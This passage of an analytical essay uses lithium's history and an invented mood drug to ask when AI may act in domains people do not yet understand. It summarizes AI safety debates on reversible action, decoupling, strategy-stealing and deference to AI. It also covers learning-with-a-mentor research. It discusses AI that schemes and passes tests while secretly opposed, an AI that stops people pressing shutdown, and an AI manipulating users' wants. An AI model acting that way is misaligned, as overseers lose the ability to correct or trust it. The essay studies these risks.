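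Nobody has yet explained how lithium works. Belmaker observes that each generation of researchers has found lithium to affect whatever biochemical system was then in fashion. According to one influential theory, lithium blocks an enzyme and so deprives overactive nerve cells of inositol, a substance they use for signaling. But when Belmaker's laboratory tested another compound that blocks the same enzyme, the compound failed to reproduce lithium's effects in important animal experiments.

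Not knowing how lithium works harms patients, though less than waiting would have. According to Belmaker, no laboratory test can predict who will respond to lithium, and chemists have no rational way to design a better version. But if doctors had insisted on knowing the mechanism first, they would still be waiting. *The ethics of clinical innovation in psychopharmacology* argues that Cade would probably not have been able to try lithium on people under today's rules, for lack of animal data, and that the risk of never discovering a drug should also be considered. That is fair for lithium, but WB's death is a reason to want some restrictions on early trials.

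### What the lithium trials missed

The trials did not reveal what lithium does to the kidneys over decades. Biopsies first showed structural damage in 1977, seven years after the American approval. An early hint came in the 1860s, when doctors noticed that lithium made patients produce more urine, according to *Key questions on the long term renal effects of lithium*.

*Lithium and nephrotoxicity* reports that when patients' kidneys fail on lithium, they do so on average at least 20 years after the first dose. An estimated 0.2 to 0.7 percent of patients reach that point, which is low but still almost eight times the risk in the general population. Earlier signs are also slow to appear. After an average of six and a half years on lithium, only 4 percent of patients have a raised level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. After 19 years,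 12 percent do. A trial lasting a year or two would almost certainly miss such a harm.

A trial can miss a rare harm even if the harm appears quickly. Suppose a drug seriously injures one patient in 10,000 and 3,000 people take it in a trial. The chance that none of them is injured is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74 percent.

Long follow-up eventually revealed the damage. *Long-Term Lithium Therapy* describes a study of patients who had taken the drug for 8 to 48 years and whose kidney function had declined about 30 percent more than it would have from aging alone. Three years after the first biopsies, Schou and a colleague had already asked whether doctors were harming patients' kidneys to protect their mental health, and whether they should stop using lithium. The two concluded that doctors should not stop. Their question was hard but clear, because everyone knew what a failing kidney was and why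 it mattered.

### Acting slowly and reversibly

If tests miss some harms, people can try to keep the ability to stop or undo them. Two AI safety researchers disagreed about how far this would help. Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment as Translation*, argued that the central problem in making AI do what people want is translating human concepts into terms the AI can use. An AI might model the world so finely that nothing in its model corresponds to a tree or a person, and a slightly wrong translation might work well for a while and then suddenly fail.

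Rohin Shah, who wrote about the post in the Alignment Newsletter, replied that if bad translation were the main danger, a better remedy would be an undo button and an AI that acts slowly. Shah assumed that nuclear power plants have similar shutdown mechanisms. Shah guessed that slow, reversible action would eliminate about 95 percent of the problems, but acknowledged that it might fail against an AI with goals of its own, which could stop people from pressing the button.

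Wentworth did not think such an AI could compete economically, because many valuable uses require fast or irreversible actions. In practice, "slow" means slow enough for a person to double-check, which makes everything very expensive. People might also fail to stop something bad because they did not understand what was happening. "Reversible" is a human concept that somebody would have to translate for the AI.

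Shah expected the expense to shrink over time. People could begin with simple tasks that are quick to check, let the AI do those without supervision once they trusted it, and then move on to harder ones. Wentworth answered that both the value and the risk lie mostly in rare cases. Solving 95 percent of the problems might therefore yield less than a tenth of the economic value, and the remaining 5 percent could be deadly if they were too rare to show up in testing.

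Shah then suggested using the first AI to help design a more reliable one. Wentworth compared this to asking a Korean-speaking friend for translation help through a dictionary that is 95 percent accurate. If the dictionary mistranslates the request, the friend will help with the wrong thing, and checking the dictionary will not reveal the mistake. People need an independent way to find out whether the AI understood them.

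For Shah, that independent check was to try things and see whether the AI did what people wanted. Shah noticed that, awkwardly, an AI could then never do anything completely new without a person there to confirm that it was what people had meant. Shah felt that this had to be wrong but could not say why. The understanding requirement is similar, because it would also have people judge each new kind of outcome. It avoids some of the effort that worried Wentworth, because people would not double-check every action in a domain they had already opened, but they would still have to learn to judge the domain first.

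### When the concept of benefit is unclear

The invented treatment for depression raises a harder problem than rare or delayed harm. A large trial could verify that patients' moods improved, but it could not verify that the treatment benefited people like the teacher who lost interest in her pupils and her music, because informed people disagree about whether she is better off.

The trial might not even record what happened to her, because its designers can measure only what they thought to ask about. A standard questionnaire might have no question about what patients used to love, in which case she would appear in the results as a complete success.

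Something similar happened with lithium, on a smaller scale. Fountoulakis reports that some of Schou's long-term patients "did not feel quite their own self". In March 1950 Cade decided that WB would be better off manic and free than frail and sick on lithium, but by May he thought the mania just as dangerous as the drug and restarted treatment. When Schou reviewed the literature in 1959, 304 of the 370 patients treated worldwide had reportedly improved, but he cautioned that the reports used different criteria for improvement.

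Still, most people could see that lithium helped. Patients, families and doctors can all recognize the benefit of spending eleven fewer weeks a year in mania, and it usually outweighs feeling slightly unlike oneself. But the invented treatment changes patients' desires so greatly that the change affects whether the treatment has done them any good.

The labels that Heidari and Mohseni propose mark findings that nobody can explain, so they would not flag this problem, which is that people no longer agree on what the finding means. Other parts of the framework fit better. Human direction lets people decide what a result means for human ends, and findings that raise such questions get priority for further study. But doctors may prescribe a treatment once trials have shown that it works, and here people disagree about what "works" should mean. If regulators take it to mean higher mood scores,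 many patients could receive the drug before anyone has settled the question.

Supporters of early action can reasonably reply that researchers can follow patients for decades, as they did with lithium, and prefer doses that wear off, so that patients who regret the change can stop. Follow-up can also reveal effects that no one thought to measure, if researchers let patients speak freely instead of only filling in questionnaires. If hundreds of patients described the same unexpected loss of attachment, researchers could name it and begin to study it, so careful use would help people understand the treatment.

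How much this helps depends on how many people take the drug in the meantime. If 100,000 start each year and a harm takes twenty years to appear, two million will have started by then. Stopping may not undo the harm. According to *Drug information update. Lithium and chronic kidney disease*, the kidneys' ability to filter blood may not recover after a patient stops taking lithium. Stopping can also be dangerous. *Lithium nephrotoxicity* describes a patient in a kidney study who came off the drug and later died by suicide.

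The drug in this example wears off, so the teacher could stop safely, but she doesn't want to. If researchers ask her in ten years whether she regrets the treatment, her answer will reflect the wants the drug gave her. They could compare her answer with what she wrote before treatment, or have patients agree at the start to spend some weeks off the drug before deciding whether to continue. Researchers can arrange this in a small trial, but it would be much harder to enforce among two million patients. Those patients would also be voters, and any government that wanted to withdraw the drug would have to persuade people who, because of the drug, no longer saw anything wrong with it.

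## The case for letting AI act while people deliberate separately

Competition can change what people want. Paul Christiano argues in an essay that making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars push people to become whoever can win, to rely on whichever AI comes first, and to adopt the ideas that spread most easily. When people deliberate instead, they learn about the world, talk to each other and settle disagreements so that they can become who they want to be. They rely on an AI only if they trust its judgment more than their own.

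Christiano expects competition to speed up over the next hundred years as AI systems take over competing from people, and he fears that this will derail deliberation. He proposes decoupling the two, so that AI systems compete while people deliberate separately. The AI systems could then act at full speed, which they could not do if they had to wait for people to understand each new domain.

### Pausing and decoupling

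Suppose Alice and Bob are rivals who have not yet worked out what they want or how to settle their differences. They could agree to stop competing until they have. Christiano calls this "a tall order", because they would have to halt any fighting and any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later. If Alice builds a chip factory during the pause, she will be stronger when it ends, so Bob has reason to object. Christiano does not dismiss such agreements, but he thinks they are uncertain and distant enough that people probably need a stopgap.

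Others have since planned a slowdown in more detail. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox describe a scenario in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, verify that both comply, and spend a decade cautiously making AI safe and spreading its power widely. Even in that scenario, the economy would grow very fast, so people would still be deliberating amid competition.

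Decoupling means letting the competition continue while trying to keep it from affecting what people conclude. People already do this to some extent when they make money first and plan to decide later what it is for, but years of competing change them. With aligned AI, meaning AI that tries to do what its users want, Alice would not have to compete herself. Her AI would run her businesses and protect her, and Bob's would do the same for him. Eventually their own efforts would matter so little to the competition that they could spend their time deliberating. Once Alice knew what she wanted, she would tell her AI how to use the influence it had gained. The chain of delegates, in which each day's user chooses whom to trust tomorrow, relies on the same division of labor.

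If the AI systems that compete best have goals of their own, Alice can keep up with Bob only by giving power to a system that will eventually compete with her as well. The future would then depend on which goals are easiest to build into an effective AI.

Christiano thinks the people who deliberate should live fairly familiar lives. They would use technology to reduce hunger and illness, but would stay isolated from what they can't comprehend and would change themselves slowly. In his view, people best understand and trust moral change when it comes from many people talking, gradually refining their norms and raising new generations.

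### Persuasion

Persuasion is part of both deliberation and competition. Alice and Bob need to talk to reconcile their wishes, learn what the other knows, and hear the best arguments from people who believe them. But they can also use these conversations to mislead each other. Each also has a motive to become smarter faster than the other, perhaps by relying on an unaligned AI, even if both would prefer to go slowly.

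People could deliberate separately for a long time, but then they could not learn from each other. When they met again, each would have to wonder whether the other had decided to become an adversary. They could instead agree not to manipulate each other, but they would have to say what counts as manipulation. Christiano sees no clean solution and doubts that people can fully separate deliberation from competition.

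An AI that deliberates on a person's behalf can still influence that person's views. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, an agent interviews its user, remembers the answers, and then joins online deliberations on questions such as whether to ban social media for people under 15. The foundation acknowledges that the interview shapes what the user thinks. For example, a parent may form a different opinion if the agent asks about dangers rather than friendships.

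The competition can also affect deliberation by shifting the balance of power. Alice and Bob might have promised to treat each other with respect while neither knew who would end up stronger. If they talk slowly while their AI systems compete quickly, one of them may be far ahead before they agree on anything, and the winner then has less reason to compromise. Christiano suggests that they could quickly make a minimal agreement not to look at the results until they have reached a better agreement. He worries less about this problem than about persuasion.

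### Copying an unaligned AI's strategy

Letting AI act while people deliberate separately would be of little use if people lost everything while deliberating to an AI that pursued its goals from the start. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, states a premise that would prevent this if true: for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that gains a similar amount of influence. That influence has to be flexible, so that people can decide later what to do with it.

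Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 percent. If the people form 99 groups, each as effective as the AI, then by symmetry all hundred parties should end up with equal influence on average. People would then keep 99 percent of the influence. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor.

The premise is most plausible for gathering resources. If an unaligned AI earns money by designing better batteries, an aligned AI can do the same and put the money in its users' account. Other strategies, such as cooperating only with those who share one's goals, depend on how common those goals are, so a majority can copy them from a minority but not vice versa.

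Christiano lists eleven ways the premise could fail and considers alignment the most important. If people can build smart AI systems but cannot align them, they may be unable to copy any strategy. For example, if every smart AI inevitably tried to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for someone who wanted paperclips.

Human weaknesses also create several strategies that only some competitors can use. An unaligned AI could threaten to release an engineered plague, but people could not make the same threat against a machine. If an aligned AI does whatever its user, Alice, wants, an unaligned AI could redirect it by changing what she wants. Alice could refuse to talk to anyone except under strict controls, but she may not be willing to live that way. A simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, may also win converts more easily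 than subtler values do, which would give its supporters a strategy that nobody else can use.

Values can also change without an attacker, as they do from one generation to the next. This does not worry Christiano much, because people today got their own values through the same process, but he would be less comfortable with changes that came from genetic engineering. Institutions may also develop their own aims, for instance if large organizations thrive by pursuing short-term measures of success.

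A minority can also gain an advantage through bargaining or by tolerating more risk. A group with 1 percent of the world's resources might threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half, and the majority could not copy the threat. Anyone who does not mind a catastrophe can use productive technologies that others consider too dangerous. AI systems whose goals are easy to write down might form an efficient coalition while people are still arguing about how to govern their own.

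People also care about things other than the distant future. If the AI invests all of its 1 percent in long-term influence and people invest only a tenth of their 99 percent, the AI makes 1/(1 + 9.9) of the total investment, or about 9 percent. The list also includes the possibility that civilizations like this one exist inside simulations. Christiano thinks this could make the best strategies very strange, but sees no particular reason it would stop people from copying them.

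He concludes that the premise is not really true but is close enough to plan around. Besides copying a minority, a large majority can simply stop it from doing something harmful.

Wei Dai objected that an AI that respects its users' wishes will also respect their mistakes, and that people may fail to copy a complex or subtle strategy because they do not understand it. Christiano replied that he had in mind a wish closer to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than to an order to start a car company. Such a wish leaves the AI free to choose the means. He added that users can't tell whether they are in control, so the AI has to go by what they would count as control if they reflected on it.

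Dai then distinguished understanding an action from merely evaluating it. People evaluate an action when they follow a procedure that produces a score, perhaps with help from other AI systems, without understanding the reasons themselves. Dai pointed out that an AI limited to actions people can understand cannot copy a superhuman strategy.

The understanding requirement is less strict than that, because people need to judge only the outcome. But an unaligned rival could use a financial strategy whose effects on other people nobody can judge. People who followed the requirement could not copy the strategy, even if a trusted procedure gave it a high score.

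### Whether people deliberate well without competition

People might also deliberate badly even if AI shielded them perfectly. Christiano admits that competition keeps people's thinking in check and that he finds removing that check scary, though on balance he still favors decoupling deliberation from competition. Today, a community with bad habits of reasoning tends to lose ground to communities with more accurate views. If AI protected that community's wealth, the community could spend enormous resources on a project nobody really likes, and others could only wait for its members to recognize their mistake.

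Dai suspects that deliberation has succeeded only because of competition. Dai argues that today's standards of reasoning came largely from the European Enlightenment and spread through conquest, or because societies adopted them to avoid conquest and to match their rivals' standard of living. Without such pressure, standards might drift as clothing fashions do, since people hold beliefs partly to signal what kind of person they are. Dai adds that new technology, such as cable news and social media, can damage standards without anyone intending it.

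Dai also asks what would motivate people to think and speak once AI systems did their competing for them. Today, much of what people say helps them gain status, advance their careers, and attract allies and mates. If their AI secures all the resources they need, they may argue more honestly or lose interest in arguing at all.

Dai estimated that people will lose more than 50 percent of the future's potential value through bad deliberation. Christiano guessed that they will lose 10 percent from "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10 percent from "hard" ones. He thought competition might halve the easy losses but would do little about most of the hard ones. On his figures, competition would save about 5 percent of the future's potential value, which decoupling would have to make up in some other way.

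Neither had much evidence for these numbers. Christiano saw little sign that societies get permanently stuck in bad habits of thought. Dai agreed that direct evidence is hard to find, because nobody can see the far future, but pointed to a severe recent decline in how people reason. Several people close to Dai had become certain that a presidential election was stolen, and Dai couldn't talk them out of it. Such cases show that people can reason badly even while competition continues, so they don't show that competition would correct bad reasoning.

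Christiano thinks the main danger among the easy failures is that people may become able to make a mistaken view permanent, for instance by having their AI commit them to it. He would restrict some binding commitments even if people wanted to make them, and would keep safer forms of competition, such as states competing to be good places to live. Restricting these commitments resembles the understanding requirement because it limits what AI may do for people until they know better what they want.

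### How long people could take

In the discussion of his essay, Christiano considered whether people had time to deliberate before settling space, where travel between stars is slow anyway. He estimated that each year of delay would lose about a billionth of the future's total value. At that rate, ten years would lose a hundred-millionth. If those ten years reduced the loss from bad deliberation by even one percentage point, the gain would be a million times the loss from delay.

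This is a strong case for patience about decisions that affect the distant future. It doesn't settle how long a sick person should wait for a cure, because a delay that hardly matters over billions of years can be long enough for that person to die. Decoupling has an advantage over a general pause, since AI systems could keep working on medicine while people put off the larger questions.

Rivals might not wait, even though little would be lost by delay. Christiano agreed that people with biological brains deliberate slowly, and that a fast-moving world might not leave them enough time. He had first imagined ten years or more, perhaps up to a generation, but conceded that this "might just not be realistic". In the outcome he thought most likely, though still not very likely, people would reach their conclusions over years or decades. Before that, somebody would quickly make agreements to keep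 slower deliberators from falling far behind. People would have to accept these agreements before they had finished deliberating, and the agreements would affect what everyone could later choose.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes that the United States and China agree to build an artificial superintelligence, or ASI, with the basic duties of a minimal state. It would protect people from violations of their rights, such as violence and theft, and prevent anyone from gaining enough force to stop it. It could keep the peace while people made up their minds. But to protect deliberation as well, it would need a rule about which kinds of persuasion violate a person's rights, and people would have to agree on that rule early.

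### Deferring to AI

Under decoupling, people still make the final decisions about what they want, but they may have to stop checking many of the earlier decisions. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* examines nearly complete deference, in which AI systems do almost all the work of building and aligning their successors, managing other dangers and choosing a strategy.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, expects that people will have to defer to AI on more and more decisions, at first to stay competitive and later because doing otherwise will be infeasible. It imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of AI copies working together for months at perhaps fifty times human speed. At that speed, each copy would do almost 17 years of human work in four months, and would lose nearly a year of work if it had to wait a week for people to answer a question. People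 might also have too little context to notice a mistake.

Redwood Research does not recommend deference as a comfortable option. It warns that deferring in a rush poses huge risks and would much prefer to buy more time. But if developers have little time and cannot get more, it thinks deference is probably the best strategy left. The AI systems would need several properties first:

- *No scheming.* They are not secretly working against people while pretending to be aligned.
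- *Corrigibility.* They follow the orders of an agreed group of people, are honest with it, do not manipulate it, and let it modify them or shut them down.
- *Wisdom.* They reason well even in areas where they get little or no feedback.
- *Good work on tasks nobody can check.* They make a real effort on messy, confusing problems, such as how to manage the risks of AI.
- *Stability.* They keep these properties through the equivalent of years or decades of work.

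Redwood Research suggests that a reasonable target is AI systems about as capable and wise as the best human experts on safety, and as well-meaning as a group of fairly virtuous researchers. The systems need not be perfect, because they could use their abilities to make their successors more aligned and wiser. Redwood Research calls this condition a "Basin of Good Deference". It is fairly confident that something like it exists, but does not know how hard it is to reach. It guesses that if developers started with a good enough system, the chance of managing the risks would be above 90 percent, even with a lead of only about a month over less careful rivals.

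That figure assumes the difficult part has gone well. Developers can test how an AI behaves, but a scheming AI would behave well in the tests, so they have to rule out scheming in some other way. Even an honest AI has to do work after the handover that nobody could have checked beforehand, on a larger scale than any test. Some of its actions, such as building a smarter AI, would be too dangerous to try out. Redwood Research expects the testing to be a mess if developers have only a few months, and much easier with a few years.

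Redwood Research would defer to AI only slightly above the minimum ability the work demands, because more capable systems are more likely to scheme and harder to oversee. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* describes a similar default in the AI 2040 plan, under which developers would hand over to the least capable systems that can do the job, after making sure those systems are aligned and competent at safety work.

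Redwood Research wants people to keep control of long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth. The AI systems would gather flexible influence and hand it back to people, as under decoupling. Forethought, a research organization, makes a case for handing control to AI systems that do moral reflection themselves. It considers the worry that these systems might reach alien conclusions, and answers that if anything is objectively valuable, people should go with that. If nothing is, it argues, reflective AI systems would just produce an improved version of human values. But people may disagree about what counts as an improvement, as they do about the teacher's new wants after the depression treatment.

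### What AI may change while people deliberate

Decoupling and deference both let AI act in new domains faster than people come to understand them. This is safe only if the AI's actions leave people's situation and concepts intact, so that people can keep deliberating, and someone has to judge whether that condition is met.

For some work, AI can plausibly act separately from people's deliberation. Alice's AI might mine asteroids or design batteries at any speed, and as long as nothing dangerous reached her, she would still mean the same things by "healthy", "free" and "fair". Requiring AI to wait for people's understanding would delay this work if people could not yet judge all its consequences. Letting AI act separately would avoid the delay and do little harm to anyone's deliberation.

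Suppose instead that Alice's AI makes money by selling the treatment for depression. Alice never takes it, and her AI keeps her safe, rich and well informed. But the treatment changes what a million other people want, and she has to work out with them what a good life is. Bob's AI may have to sell something similar to keep up, so neither Alice nor Bob can solve the problem by holding back alone.

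Another problem, raised by a commenter on Christiano's essay, is that what a user intends may not be well defined in a strange or complex enough situation. Competition tends to create such situations, because each side tries to surprise the other by acting in ways the other has no concepts for. The user would then have to deliberate further to tell the AI what to do, although decoupling was supposed to spare them from deliberating under pressure.

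For example, suppose Alice has told her AI to keep her in control of her wealth. Some years later, her wealth consists of promises between AI systems that no court has ever considered, and her AI can honor them only by consulting Bob's AI. She receives money whenever she asks for it. As with the strawberry built from scratch, there may be no right answer to whether she still controls her wealth. Her AI could predict what she would say after reflection, but different ways of reflecting might lead her to different answers.

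Deference faces the same difficulty, but at a higher speed. Redwood Research notes that AI systems will have to extend unclear concepts to new cases, such as deciding what counts as manipulation by an AI far smarter than people. Redwood accepts that the systems may not extend these concepts quite as people would have wished, and hopes they will ask people for advice when it would help. It also hopes that extending the concepts is much easier than working out everything people value. That may be so, but a mistake about manipulation could distort the deliberation people would need to discover the mistake.

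Combining the two approaches could therefore limit the understanding requirement to fewer domains. AI could act at full speed wherever its work stayed away from people's lives and minds, while people would first have to understand anything that affected how they think, what they want or who controls their affairs. They would then have much less to learn. But they would have to watch the boundary continually, because a competing AI gains from finding new ways to influence people, and some of these may look like ordinary business at first.

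## Whether anyone can tell that a domain is new or well enough understood

People can follow the understanding requirement only if they can tell where their understanding ends. An AI permitted to treat depression would have to notice when a drug also changes what patients want, which its permission doesn't cover. People would then have to find out whether they understand such changes or only feel that they do. Researchers have made some progress on getting AI to notice when it has entered a new domain, but mostly by assuming that it can ask someone who knows the right answer.

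### Learning with a mentor

Most learning algorithms find out what works by trying everything, which would be a bad way to learn surgery. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let the learner ask a mentor instead. At each of T steps, the learner meets a situation x and either chooses an action or asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do. Every action y has some probability μ(x, y) of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any harm that nobody can repair, but the learner never sees these probabilities. Multiplying them over all the steps gives the chance of getting through without a catastrophe. The learner's *regret* R is how far its chance falls short of the mentor's:

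R = ∏ μ(x, mentor's action) − ∏ μ(x, learner's action)

The learner needs some way to apply the mentor's advice to situations it has not asked about. Plaut and his co-authors assume *local generalization*, which means that what the mentor does in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for some constant L and any two situations x and x′:

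|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

A follow-up by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, gives the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimeters wide, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimeters, a good description of X-rays would have to place the two spots far apart.

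Local generalization alone does not protect the learner. The 2024 paper proves that if the learner asks the mentor at an ever smaller share of steps, its worst-case expected regret approaches 1 as T grows, which means it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides situations into many small sections. The right action in one section gives no information about the right action in the next, so the learner can only guess in sections it has never asked about.

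The learner does much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. It then mostly follows the policies that have matched the mentor best. Before taking an action, it checks whether the mentor chose that action in a sufficiently similar earlier situation, and asks the mentor if not. Its expected regret shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(2n+1)), where T is the length of the run and n is the number of features that describe a situation. Over a long enough run, the learner becomes almost as safe as the mentor and hardly ever needs to ask.

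The 2025 paper extends this to learners that also have to do useful work where they cannot undo their actions. The number of questions grows roughly like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps the learner takes and n is the number of features describing each situation. Leaving constants aside, a million steps would require about 32,000 questions with one feature and about 530,000 with ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also needs, in effect, a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and building one is a major open problem.

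### Avoiding what has never happened

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that decides when to defer to a mentor without using a measure of distance. The agent starts with a large collection of possible models of the world and updates the probability of each as it gains experience. It selects the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, say 99 percent, then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across them. It defers to the mentor if the mentor might do much better, or if every plan could turn out to be worthless.

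Let E be an event that has never happened. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the probability that the agent first gave to the true model of the world, and c is a constant that depends on E. The product c × w is the starting probability of a gloomy rival model, which agrees with the truth until E happens and then predicts no reward ever again. Experience cannot count against this rival while E has not happened, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps taking it seriously and avoids E. If the rival started at 1 in 1,000, an agent with β = 99.999 percent would have at least a 99 percent chance of never being the first to cause E.

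The result is attractive for new domains because designers do not have to describe E, or even think of it. But the agent's collection has to include both the true model and models that can detect E. For any rich collection, the calculations would take far too long. Cohen and Hutter offer the agent as an ideal that practical systems might approximate.

The guarantee also concerns precedent, not understanding. The agent would avoid a harmless new event as readily as a dangerous one. The protection against E ends as soon as the mentor causes E once. If a single doctor prescribes the drug that changes what patients want, without foreseeing the change, the agent has a precedent even though people understand no more than before.

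### When the mentor is a beginner too

Both approaches compare the AI with its mentor, so they are of little use if the mentor is likely to be wrong. Plaut and colleagues think that anyone using AI where the stakes are high should make sure the mentor is almost always safe. They suggest that if no such mentor is available, it may be better not to use AI there at all.

In a domain that is new to everyone, there is no such mentor. The overseers who blamed influenza on miasma would have confidently told an AI whether its lamps had removed the miasma, although the question no longer had a right answer. Having a mentor watch and step in may not help either. Cohen and Hutter warn that a person may fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even one too complex for the person to stumble into alone.

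A system that asks for help could still be useful under the understanding requirement if people took its question as a sign that they may have reached the edge of a domain, and the AI waited while they studied the case. But that works only if the AI asks at the right moments.

### Why a new domain can look familiar

Engineers often try to detect unfamiliar cases by training a system to sort familiar ones, then checking whether a new case makes it uncertain or produces unusual activity inside it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that small fixes can't make this reliable. They trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a standard detector could tell images of dogs from the familiar ones. It scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because the classifier had learned to tell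 cats from vehicles without needing to learn how cats differ from dogs.

An AI trained to judge treatments by mood, sleep and appetite could fail in the same way. Its training would not require it to track whether a patient still loves music, so the drug that changes what people want might look like an ordinary antidepressant.

*Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) gives some reason to hope that people can tell when a domain is new to a model. Its experiments used microscope images and rangoli, a South Asian decorative art, neither of which was a category in the models' training. The models' internal activity varied more among images of one new kind than among images of a familiar kind, and they assigned the new images to many unrelated labels. Someone who had collected such images could therefore notice that the models lacked a concept for them. But the researchers already knew which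 images belonged together, and in a new domain people still have to find that out.

AI agents have become much better at noticing when they lack information. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed, blurred or contradicted three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Agents from early 2026 solved 75 to 89 percent of the tasks when they had every fact, but only 4 to 24 percent when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask. On Scale Labs' current leaderboard for the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6, the best of those agents, scores 38, and the leading model scores 80.

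Instructions also affect how many tasks an agent solves. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) rewrote the guidance for two coding agents. The share of tasks solved rose from 7 to 53 percent for Codex, but only from 3 to 15 percent for Claude Code.

However, the benchmark's designers accepted a missing fact only if it had a single unambiguous answer, and the simulated colleague always knew the answer. An agent can therefore get a perfect score without having to notice that a question has no answer, or that the person it asks is guessing. Those cases matter most for the understanding requirement, so people would have to notice some of them themselves.

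### Illusions of understanding

People are not reliable judges of their own understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this. They taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and had them rate how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these, answered a question about each that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

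Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Participants overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, stories such as film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later studies also found the illusion in experts and children.

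One cause may be that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone connecting a phone to a speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. The understanding requirement is mainly about outcomes, so illusions about zippers do not prove that people would misjudge what a treatment does for patients. Such illusions matter more in cases like the teacher on the depression drug, where judging the outcome takes some knowledge of the mechanism.

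AI could strengthen the illusion of understanding. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners seem especially likely to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may believe they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. Under the requirement, people would learn about new domains largely from AI explanations, so they would be exposed to both effects.

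In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) apply the idea to scientists. They reviewed about a hundred papers, books and other works, according to HealthExec's *3 'illusions,' 3 'visions' that AI-using researchers need to know to avoid*. They warn of a phase of science "in which we produce more but understand less". The magazine Huxley lists the three illusions they describe. Scientists may mistake an AI's knowledge for their own. They may focus on questions that AI can test and lose sight of the rest, for example by studying simulated people and ignoring behavior that nobody can simulate. They may also believe that AI is more objective than it is.

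Messeri and Crockett argue from the literature and did not measure how often scientists fall for these illusions. Still, the second illusion would be particularly troublesome for the depression drug, because a team could answer every question its AI can test and feel that it had covered the whole subject.

### Testing understanding

Since confidence is a poor guide, people would have to show their understanding by using it, such as by predicting consequences that nobody has seen yet. Suppose clinicians have studied the depression drug for a year and 100 volunteers are about to take a dose that wears off. The clinicians write down what they expect each volunteer to care about in three months, and may not change their forecasts later. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) recommends a similar practice for science generally, because it is hard to keep an illusion of understanding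 after a recorded prediction has failed.

The forecasts have to beat a simple rule. If 80 of the 100 volunteers lose interest in their work, anyone who predicts this for everybody will be right 80 times, so clinicians who are right 82 times have learned little about individual patients. The volunteers also have to be real. If the AI both taught the clinicians and simulated the volunteers, a mistake in its teaching could also appear in the simulation, making the forecasts look excellent.

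Testing predictions cannot reveal slow effects before they occur. Nor does accurate prediction settle whether an effect is good, since a clinician might foresee exactly how the teacher will change and not know whether the change is good for her.

Examiners can also question people about their explanations. They might give clinicians ten pairs of explanations and ask which one in each pair contains a serious mistake. Someone guessing would have about a 1 percent chance of getting at least nine right. The clinicians would then defend their choices against a critic who looks for gaps. The critic could be a second AI, but a very persuasive one might talk people out of correct answers, and a failure would then reflect the critic's skill more than the clinicians' understanding.

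Neither test shows whether a concept is determinate. To check that, examiners could ask several informed judges to decide separately, from the same cases, whether each patient benefited. They would have to allow for agreement by chance. If two judges each answer "yes" for a random 90 percent of patients, they will agree on about 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of cases. If real judges with the same rate of "yes" answers agree on 91 percent, they are only halfway from chance to perfect agreement, because (91 − 82) / (100 − 82) = 0.5.

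When the judges disagree, examiners can give them more facts. If the disagreement shrinks, some judges were probably badly informed. If it persists, as it would over the teacher, the concept may not settle the case. The judges could then answer the more specific questions that might replace "benefited", to see whether they agree on those.

Agreement among judges does not prove that they are right. Doctors once agreed that miasma caused disease, and judges who all learned from the same AI may share its mistakes. It would be safer if some judges learned from other teachers and from patients.

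Agreement could also help people notice that an AI has strayed into a new domain. Judges might examine a random sample of its outcomes every month. If 2 percent of all outcomes were of a puzzling new kind, a sample of 150 would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) of including at least one. This check doesn't depend on the AI's ability to recognize its own limits, but it finds new cases only after they have occurred and would probably miss very rare ones.

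### How much understanding is enough

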